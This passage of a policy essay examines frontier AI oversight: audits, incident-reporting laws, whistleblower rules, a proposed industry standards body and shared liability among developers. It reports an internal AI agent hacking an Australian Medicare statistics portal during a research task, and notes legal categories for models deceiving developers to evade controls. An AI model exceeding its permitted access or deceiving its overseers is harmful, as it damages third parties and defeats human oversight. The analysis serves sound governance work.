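Checking that risk is low would require much more. Someone other than the company would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the auditor would have to judge whether the company's tests could reveal that much risk. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to this, since METR judges Anthropic's argument as well as its paperwork. The EU Code also goes further than the state laws. A developer must justify to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, although it still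 proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. It must also normally bring in independent evaluators, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release.

A procedural audit is still useful because it can establish, with little room for dispute, whether a company skipped its own tests. A company that skips them does not know what risk it is running. Auditors with enough access can also find weaknesses that the company has missed. In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in one company's internal monitoring.

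### Independent auditors and levels of assurance

Illinois bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety or employ people who are. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

These rules don't address the most familiar problem, which is that the company chooses its auditor and can replace it the next year. If the yearly fee is $2 million and the auditor hopes to keep the client for five years, an unfavorable first report puts the remaining $8 million at risk. This creates pressure on the auditor even if the contract doesn't mention it. A state could remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors itself, or by requiring a single multi-year term that the company can't shorten or renew. The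 second option would probably be easier while few firms are competent to do the work. The 2026 accord doesn't address this problem either.

Even an independent auditor can miss a great deal if it has little time or access. To address this, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Gallagher mentions in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that AVERI is starting to build the means of verification.

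Readers could use the grades to judge how much confidence a finding deserves. "We found no material deviations" means little if the auditor spent two weeks with documents that the company selected, and much more if the auditor had a year of access to its logs and staff. A regulator could ask for a higher level of assurance as models became more dangerous. But a high level of assurance would not mean that a company was safe, since an auditor could be very confident that the company's risk was too high, or that it had faithfully followed a weak framework.

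### The Medicare breach and the duty to report

An incident in Australia is a good test of the reporting rules. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed a government address for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

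Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to warn about its breach of an Australian health department website, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The warning came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. Yet OpenAI probably missed no deadline under the American laws, and it may have missed none under the European rules.

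SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. It requires a report in four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

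The agent injured nobody and, according to the government, accessed no personal information. It broke into somebody else's system, but nothing in the published timeline indicates that it deceived OpenAI. So none of the four seems to fit. LawAI, which studies AI law, found it "far from clear" whether the reporting laws covered an earlier breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, concluded that SB 53 had not covered that breach, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake.

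The EU Code is more likely to apply, because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. It is uncertain whether that includes an internal agent breaking into a computer in Australia. A report under the Code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and one under SB 53 would have gone to California. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027. An inquiry is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

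If the American deadlines had applied from August 12, California's would have expired on August 27 and a 72-hour deadline on August 15. Under either, the warning would have come at least two weeks earlier. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because the deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. A developer that rarely searches its own logs will find fewer incidents to report. Requiring companies to search their logs at stated intervals would probably help more than shortening the deadline.

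The larger gap is that most of the definitions cover only incidents in which somebody has been hurt. Break-ins that do no harm are far more common than catastrophes, so they offer more evidence about how well each company controls its models. Requiring companies to report every unauthorised intrusion would produce many trivial reports, but regulators could sort them. The public will still see little of what regulators learn. From January 2027, California must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous, combined form. As with the six developers' incident counts, a total makes it hard to notice one careless company.

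California may soon ask AI developers for more than reporting. OpenAI itself urged the state to do so in August, according to Fortune (2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

### Staff who raise the alarm

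Employees can see much that an annual auditor will miss. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

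This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed it, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Other employees in California can rely on an older law, but it protects only reports that the employer has broken a rule. SB 53 sets no limit on risk, so a company can be dangerous without breaking any rule. An engineer outside the safety team who sees such a danger may therefore have little protection for reporting it.

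Illinois has similar rules, and METR thinks a change to the state's general whistleblower law may even protect people who go to the press. The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. In the EU, a separate directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

### Who writes the rules

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that companies largely write the rules they are held to. In August 2025, for example, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. Under SB 53, the attorney general might have a case against a company that did this, but not against one that had promised only to "consider" honesty tests, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

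Gallagher thinks Anthropic has already responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate framework for complying with it. Gallagher considers this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding safeguards. Anthropic would probably do well in an audit of its compliance with the thinner document. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

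A company can also amend its legal framework without anyone's permission, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Gallagher reports that Dean Ball sees it as something of a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive. Ball argues that the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience supports him to some extent, as its tests of biological knowledge stopped being informative within a few years. If a law had required those tests by name, auditors would now be checking for tests that are no longer informative.

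But Ball's argument is mainly about technical methods. A legislature could leave the choice of tests open and still require every framework to state a limit on risk, or require companies to give notice before weakening their frameworks. Gallagher prefers the model used in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Under that model, experts could update the rules quickly, and companies would no longer write their own.

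### When every company complies

SB 53 includes a finding that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but its duties all apply to companies individually. None of the four sets of rules limits the developers' combined risk, so every company could comply while that risk stayed too high.

This could happen even if the frameworks were fairly strict. Six developers that each keep their yearly risk at 0.5% stay just within the 3% limit from the earlier example. If four more enter the market with the same framework and follow it perfectly, the total rises to 4.9%. To meet the limit, each of the ten would have to stay at about 0.3%, but no law would require any of them to change its framework. The revenue threshold adds to the problem, because a well-funded company with a powerful model and no sales has few obligations in the three states beyond a basic report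 with each model, honest statements about risk, prompt incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Regulators are nevertheless in a better position than anyone else to notice the total risk across developers. California's Office of Emergency Services already collects confidential summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, and the AI Office receives reports on each signatory's models. An official could compare them and at least roughly estimate the total. The state laws do not require anyone to do this, and the risks would be hard to add up if companies measure them differently.

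The sponsors of the three state laws do not think the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they call coordinated efforts to pace AI development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe. They want the developers to immediately begin negotiating a joint framework that third parties can verify, because they expect the technology to move faster than governments.

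## An industry body that checks its own members

The sponsors of the state laws want developers to agree on a framework themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to plan a private standards body that could write one, and they hope to launch it by early 2027. An industry that checks itself has a conflict of interest, but it also has expertise and access that few outsiders can match. American chemical companies tried checking themselves in the 1990s and mostly failed, at least on pollution. American nuclear operators probably succeeded, with a great deal of help from a regulator.

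### A standards body for frontier models

The idea gained momentum from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. On July 14, 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight. The industry would pay for most of it, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would work roughly as follows:

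1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer is a "Frontier Lab".
2. Frontier Labs voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
3. The body updates its tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers help to write the early ones, but later it writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
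4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

The scheme's threshold depends on what a model can do, so it would cover well-funded companies with no sales, which the state laws mostly miss. Its main gap is that the review takes place in the last month before release. That is too late for several of the break-ins of 2026, which happened while companies were testing models or using them internally. "Up to 30 days" is also loose, since a developer that handed over its model two days before release would arguably comply.

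Like the state laws, the scheme mostly treats developers one at a time. Only the last step concerns their combined risk.

### How FINRA works

Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices American brokerage firms. It makes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Members' fees fund this work.

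FINRA gets its power from compulsory membership. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every few years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it, or bar a broker from the industry for life.

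The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA, hears appeals from members FINRA has punished, and can bring its own cases. If FINRA were too lenient with its members, the SEC would have the authority to act.

Even so, FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. He ran it through an advisory business that was largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction. The SEC, which did have jurisdiction over that business, also missed the fraud.

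### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis wanted the new body running "before year-end" and called the signals from the Trump administration "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly praised the idea (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after the proposal appeared that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

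The federal part stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The three companies carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. It appears not to have launched by early December.

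*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that reporting by 李, gives the most detail. The White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubt it has the resources to keep up.

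The table compares FINRA with both versions of the AI body.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, to do business with the public | Not at first; later, for any frontier model deployed in the United States | Undecided |
| Rules | Binding; most need SEC approval | Tests that later become binding; other good practices encouraged | Planned for testing, incident reports and earlier promises |
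| Examinations | Regular inspections of firms | Tests of models | Outside testing and accredited auditors; its own testing undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Later, no US deployment for a model that fails | None announced |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |

The Authority would borrow FINRA's rule-writing and perhaps some of its examinations, but not its enforcement powers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), thinks that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She would add common measurements, a way to report failed checks to outsiders, a duty to fix the faults, and clarity about who is responsible for what. The Authority could supply the measurements fairly soon, but without penalties it would find it harder to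 impose a duty to fix faults.

The Authority's most useful early function may be accrediting auditors. Signatories of the 2026 accord can choose almost anyone as their auditor. If the Authority published a list of competent and independent auditors, a company that hired someone else would have to explain its choice.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, describes plans to advance safety evaluations and build a public library of solutions. The Forum soon created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research and published a paper on red-teaming, according to its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. It helps members share knowledge but does not inspect, grade or punish them. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that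 another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public came to distrust even chemical companies with no connection to the plant. Their main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and they reported their own progress. In the early years, no outsider checked the reports, and the association did not punish members that fell short.

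Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data on several thousand chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, taken from the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants report the chemicals they release each year. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals can do far more harm per kilogram than others, and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. This let them study separately which companies joined and how fast members improved after joining.

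Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, which alone would not count against the programme, since they had the most to fix. But members also improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

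One weakness is that plants reported their own releases. If joining made a company count its pollution more carefully, its record would look worse even if its conduct improved. But in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result with a different method and data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

The same two researchers also found that members had far fewer accidents, roughly three fewer per 100 plants each year. One plausible explanation is that an accident destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas a little extra pollution costs the company little and is hard to notice. This would be moderately good news for AI, because companies might cooperate sincerely to stop their models from breaking into strangers' computers, though they might do much less about a danger that nobody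 can see yet.

The association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. The requirement applied to all members at about the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other changes. Studies of other schemes are somewhat encouraging. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental standard that relies on outside auditors, cut their emissions faster than similar uncertified plants.

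A certificate is less reliable, though, when the auditor has an incentive to please the company being audited. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI standards body could copy this fairly easily by collecting fees from its members and assigning the auditors itself.

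### Peer inspection in nuclear power

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made the public afraid of every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could put them all out of business.

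Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching crews work, reviewing maintenance records and interviewing staff. In these peer inspections, people who do the same job elsewhere judge the plant staff's work. A visiting shift supervisor may notice within an hour that a control-room crew has become sloppy, which would be hard to detect from paperwork.

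The team reports to the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public never sees the grade, but INPO has let chief executives learn how their peers' plants compare. Rees thought embarrassment in front of other executives was a powerful motive. The operators' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

INPO keeps its findings confidential so that staff will speak freely. It gave reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, on condition that the NRC did not publish them. A public-interest group spent years suing for their release, and a federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992. The public could accept this secrecy more easily because the NRC ran its own inspections, published most of its results and could close a plant.

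Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much INPO depended on that power. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, but too little changed. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment for the company's directors, and top executives soon left. Rees describes the regulator as a gorilla in the closet, a threat INPO usually didn't need to use as long as everyone knew about it.

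Safety improved greatly in the following decades. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Reactor output also rose from less than 60% of the maximum to about 90%, which at least indicates that operators were not making their plants safer by running them less.

It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC tightened its rules after the same accident, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Changes in the electricity market also mattered. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that plants that passed to new owners selling power at market prices were at least as safe afterwards, and by some measures safer. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion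 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

Still, INPO probably helped. It found specific faults that operators then fixed, and the chief executives who paid for it accepted its uncomfortable inspections for decades.

### Whether AI developers would check each other honestly

An AI accident could also hurt the whole industry. After a disaster involving one company's model, governments might restrict every similar model, so each developer has some reason to want its rivals inspected properly. (A later section considers how shared liability could strengthen that reason.)

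Nuclear operators mostly did not compete in 1979, because nearly all of them were local monopolies. If a reactor in Ohio shut down, its customers could not switch to a company in Georgia. AI customers can change suppliers quickly, so a modest accident at one developer may send business to the others, and only a large one is sure to hurt them all. Developers therefore share the strongest interest in preventing catastrophes, with which they have the least experience, and a weaker interest in preventing the small incidents that inspectors could learn from.

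Secrecy is also a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. A nuclear operator lost little by letting a colleague watch its maintenance crew, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn valuable training methods. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence even from the published assessment by METR, which does not sell a competing model. The inspectors would therefore probably have to be permanent staff of the industry body, with strict limits on moving to a developer afterwards. That would lose some of the benefit of using peers, because permanent inspectors can fall behind the state of the art.

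Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has proposed a version that reveals less to competitors. According to Rubio-Licht, he wants American companies and three or four leading Chinese ones to test each other's models before release. A rival can attack a finished model without seeing how the developer trained it, and has the skill and motive to find faults. Someone would need to check its findings, since it might exaggerate them to delay a competitor. The rival also wouldn't learn how the developer uses the model internally.

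Retaliation is a bigger worry in a small group. INPO had dozens of members, so an operator that received a harsh grade could not easily retaliate against the people responsible. If three developers inspect each other, each knows that any company it criticises will later inspect it, and they may become lenient without ever discussing it. A damning report in the new body's first year would also hurt all three, since the body is meant partly to reassure the public.

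Confidential grades would reduce that pressure, as they did at INPO. But the Authority would have no equivalent of the NRC, and if it kept its findings secret, nobody else could force a company to act on them. It would need to publish more than INPO does, including at least the names of companies that refused an inspection or missed a deadline for fixing a serious fault.

The founders might also use standards to keep competitors out. 李 reports a concern that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects start-ups and universities but not a company that is about to catch up. An established developer can easily afford an expensive test that could delay a smaller one by months. The three companies are dominant competitors writing rules for their own market, so antitrust law limits what they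 can agree on. Giving outsiders a majority on the board and letting any company appeal its classification would make abuse harder.

The opposite danger is that too few companies join. Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to join in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. In the six-developer example, suppose that three developers join and that each of the three outsiders has a yearly risk of 1%. The outsiders alone produce a combined risk of 2.97%. To keep the total under 3%, the members would have to reduce their own combined risk to almost zero, about 0.03%.

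Foreign competitors make this harder. INPO could cover every American reactor because reactors don't move, but people can download a Chinese open-weight model anywhere. Under Hassabis's proposal, foreign models would eventually have to pass the same tests before deployment in the United States. That would give Chinese companies that want American customers a reason to submit to testing, but it would do little about companies that sell mainly elsewhere or criminals who already have a copy of a model.

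The missing penalty is probably the easiest problem to fix. A company expelled from FINRA loses the right to trade with the public, and an operator outside INPO would lose its insurance, but a developer that left the Authority now would lose very little. Large customers, cloud providers or insurers could change this by refusing to deal with frontier developers that lacked a current certificate, and the US government could require one from its suppliers. Congress could go further and make some outside checking compulsory. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators while they build their models. At least one of the Authority's founders therefore accepts that the industry should not rely on voluntary checks alone.

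## Making developers jointly liable for the largest harms

Members of an industry body would have a stronger reason to check each other if each lost money when another caused a disaster. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law that would have this effect. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would together have to pay the rest, which is the residual liability. Nuclear operators accepted peer inspection partly because they feared for their whole industry, and the proposed law would give AI developers a direct financial reason as well.

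### The proposal

Friedman's proposal is modeled on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer fails, the association in each state pays customers' claims up to a limit and charges the cost to the other insurers licensed there. Friedman thinks a similar arrangement would help with three problems in AI.

One problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the damages it owes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for a disaster of that size. Its victims would go without most of their compensation, and the company has no financial reason to guard against the part of the damage it could never pay for. Another is the race between developers, each of which fears that rivals will exploit its caution. Friedman also points out that AI changes faster than regulators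 can write rules, which he calls the pacing problem, and that companies know more about AI than regulators do.

The scheme would cover all frontier AI companies, so a law would have to define that group, perhaps by borrowing the thresholds in the state laws. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating that risk with a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in the company's models and its AI revenue. Guaranty associations mostly charge insurers by the premiums they collect, so this part of the plan works more like the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges riskier banks more.

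Friedman would leave the companies to work out how to influence each other. They might sign agreements that require certain safety practices and outside audits, or develop and share tools for controlling AI. Friedman's shorter account, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, compares them to large American law firms, which compete fiercely but jointly own insurers that cover their members. An insurer owned by AI developers could offer basic cover to those that met minimum standards and more cover to those that did better. The companies' strongest power over each other would probably be refusing to insure a careless member. Because these agreements would be between competitors, Friedman suggests that the law include an explicit antitrust exemption.

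### A $500 billion accident

Suppose company F causes $500 billion of damage but can pay only $200 billion. Five other companies must then cover the remaining $300 billion in proportion to their riskiness. The riskiness scores below are invented. The last column shows how much each company would save, on average, if F cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point.

| Company | Riskiness score | Share of the $300 billion | Average saving if F's risk falls by one point |
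|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | $90 billion | $0.90 billion |
| B | 25 | $75 billion | $0.75 billion |
| C | 20 | $60 billion | $0.60 billion |
| D | 15 | $45 billion | $0.45 billion |
| E | 10 | $30 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Total | 100 | $300 billion | $3 billion |

Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to society but only $2 billion to F, because F can lose no more than $200 billion. If the necessary precaution costs $3 billion, financial reasons alone will not lead F to take it. The scheme leaves F's calculation unchanged, but it gives the other five, who would together gain $3 billion from the precaution, good reason to cover the $1 billion shortfall or to press F into taking the precaution.

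None of them would do this alone, since even A would save only $0.9 billion. Any two of A, B and C could profitably pay together, but each would prefer to leave it to the others. The scheme therefore gives the companies a new collective action problem, which is who will watch F. This problem is easier than the original because five companies can meet and divide the cost, but they still have to arrange it.

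### Why divided rewards weaken effort

The economist Bengt Holmström studied this difficulty in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which asks how to pay team members when nobody can observe individual effort, only the team's total output. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care or make less effort when others bear part of the resulting loss.

Suppose that two members make efforts e₁ and e₂ and produce e₁ + e₂ between them. An effort of e costs the member who makes it e²/2. The team's gain after costs is

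e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2

The team's gain is largest when both efforts are 1, because beyond that point extra effort costs more than it produces. The gain is then 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. But if the members split the output equally, each bears the whole cost of its extra effort and receives only half of what that effort produces. The first member maximises (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2, which gives an effort of 0.5. The second does the same, and the team's gain falls to 0.75. With six members and equal shares, each would make an effort of only one sixth.

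Holmström proved that no way of dividing the output fixes this if the members always divide exactly what they produce. Border (2004) goes through the proof in a set of teaching notes, *Moral hazard in teams*. Both members start with an effort of 1. If one slacks a little and output falls by 0.01, that member saves about 0.01 in effort, so its pay has to fall by at least that much to deter it. Nobody knows who slacked, so the other member's pay has to fall by the same amount. Total pay must therefore fall by at least about 0.02, but output has fallen by only 0.01.

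The solution is to stop dividing all the output among the members. For example, an outsider could collect the output and pay each member 0.75 if the total reached 2, and nothing otherwise. If one member makes an effort of 1, the other does best to do the same. One drawback is that the outsider keeps the remaining 0.5, or everything if the team falls short. Another is that a member who expects the other to do nothing does best to do nothing too, because reaching 2 alone would cost 2 and earn only 0.75.

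### Charging every polluter for the total

Farms along a river pose much the same problem. A regulator can measure the fertiliser in the water but cannot trace it to particular farms, and the amount also depends on the weather. Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed charging every farm according to the total. In a conference version, Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, set out the payment for farm i as

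Tᵢ = tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ if x is above x̄, and Tᵢ = tᵢ(x − x̄) if it is not

Here x is the measured pollution and x̄ is the target. The regulator sets tᵢ, the charge for each unit above the target, and kᵢ, a fixed penalty for missing it. When pollution is below the target, the first term is negative and the farm receives a subsidy. Either the per-unit term or the fixed penalty can work alone.

The incentive returns because each farm pays for all of any extra harm instead of a fraction. In the two-member example, suppose a unit of effort prevents $1 of pollution damage. If the two farms split the bill, each saves 50 cents per unit and makes an effort of 0.5, but if each pays the full $1, each makes an effort of 1. The regulator doesn't need to know what each farm did.

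One drawback is that the regulator collects $2 for each extra $1 of damage. Segerson saw no reason why a regulator's payments should balance, but acknowledged other drawbacks. Subsidies could far exceed the benefit of cleaner water, since every farm is paid for the whole improvement. The regulator also needs to estimate how each farm's precautions affect the river, and the calculation assumes that farms care only about their average payments. Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987) showed that Holmström's remedy does not generally work when people also dislike uncertainty.

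Under a full charge of this kind, each of six AI developers would owe $500 billion for the same accident, or $3 trillion in total. Friedman's scheme would collect the $500 billion once, which is enough to compensate the victims but leaves each company with only part of the incentive. His scheme also requires a court to decide who caused the harm, whereas Segerson's would still work if criminals had used several companies' models and nobody could tell which one mattered.

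### Group charges in the laboratory

*Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards* (Spraggon, 2002) tested four group charges with volunteers playing for money. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) used the same design to study what happens when players know less about each other.

In each of 25 rounds, six people each chose a pollution level between 0 and 100. A higher level earned the player more, up to 25 in laboratory money, so without a charge everyone would do best to choose 100. Under one version of Segerson's scheme, each player paid 0.3 for every unit by which the group's total exceeded 150 and received 0.3 for every unit below it. Under these rules, each player would earn the most by choosing 25, whatever the others chose.

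| Choices | Group total | Charge to each player | What players earn in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six choose 25 | 150 | 0 | 13.75 each |
| Five choose 25 and one chooses 100 | 225 | 22.50 | −8.75 for each of the five; 2.50 for the sixth |
| All six choose 0 | 0 | −45 (a subsidy) | 50 each |

The charge controlled the total well. When all six players had the same payoffs and knew it, their total averaged 158, and the group achieved 96% of the possible improvement over having no charge.

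It was much less fair to individuals. As the second row illustrates, a careless player hurts itself but hurts the careful ones even more. Spraggon found that players could face "hefty fines" even when they chose exactly the right number. In groups with three large and three small polluters, the large ones should in theory have chosen 50 and the small ones 0, and all six would have earned the same. In fact the large ones chose 35 on average and the small ones 22. The large polluters were making up for the small ones, and they earned about 7 Canadian dollars each, against 14 for the small ones. When players in such groups knew nothing about the others, the total rose to 197, and the large polluters were bankrupt in 40 of their 225 turns.

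The last row of the table shows the opportunity for collusion. If all the players agreed to choose 0, they would cut pollution much further than was worthwhile and collect a large subsidy for it. *Nonpoint Source Pollution and Cooperation* (Millock and Salanié, 2005) treats cooperation between polluters as a general objection to such charges, because a regulator who assumes that farms act separately will set the wrong charges if they cooperate.

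*Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments* (Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas, 2005) compared several schemes in a game where pollution also harmed the polluters. A charge on total pollution, without subsidies, was very efficient and reliable. A fixed group fine did fairly well. A scheme combining charges and subsidies left players worse off than no regulation, and its effects varied widely. So if a government applied group charges to AI developers, it should probably not reward them for years with little harm.

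These experiments support the basic economics, but the players could see the group's total after every round and had 25 chances to learn from it. AI developers might not get any.

### Carelessness at other companies' expense

The obvious objection to Friedman's scheme is moral hazard, since a company may take less care to prevent a disaster if its rivals will pay for part of it. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. In the example, F loses its $200 billion with or without the scheme, so it has no new reason to be careless. If rivals instead started paying once F had paid $100 billion, cutting its risk by one percentage point would save F only $1 billion on average, instead of $2 billion.

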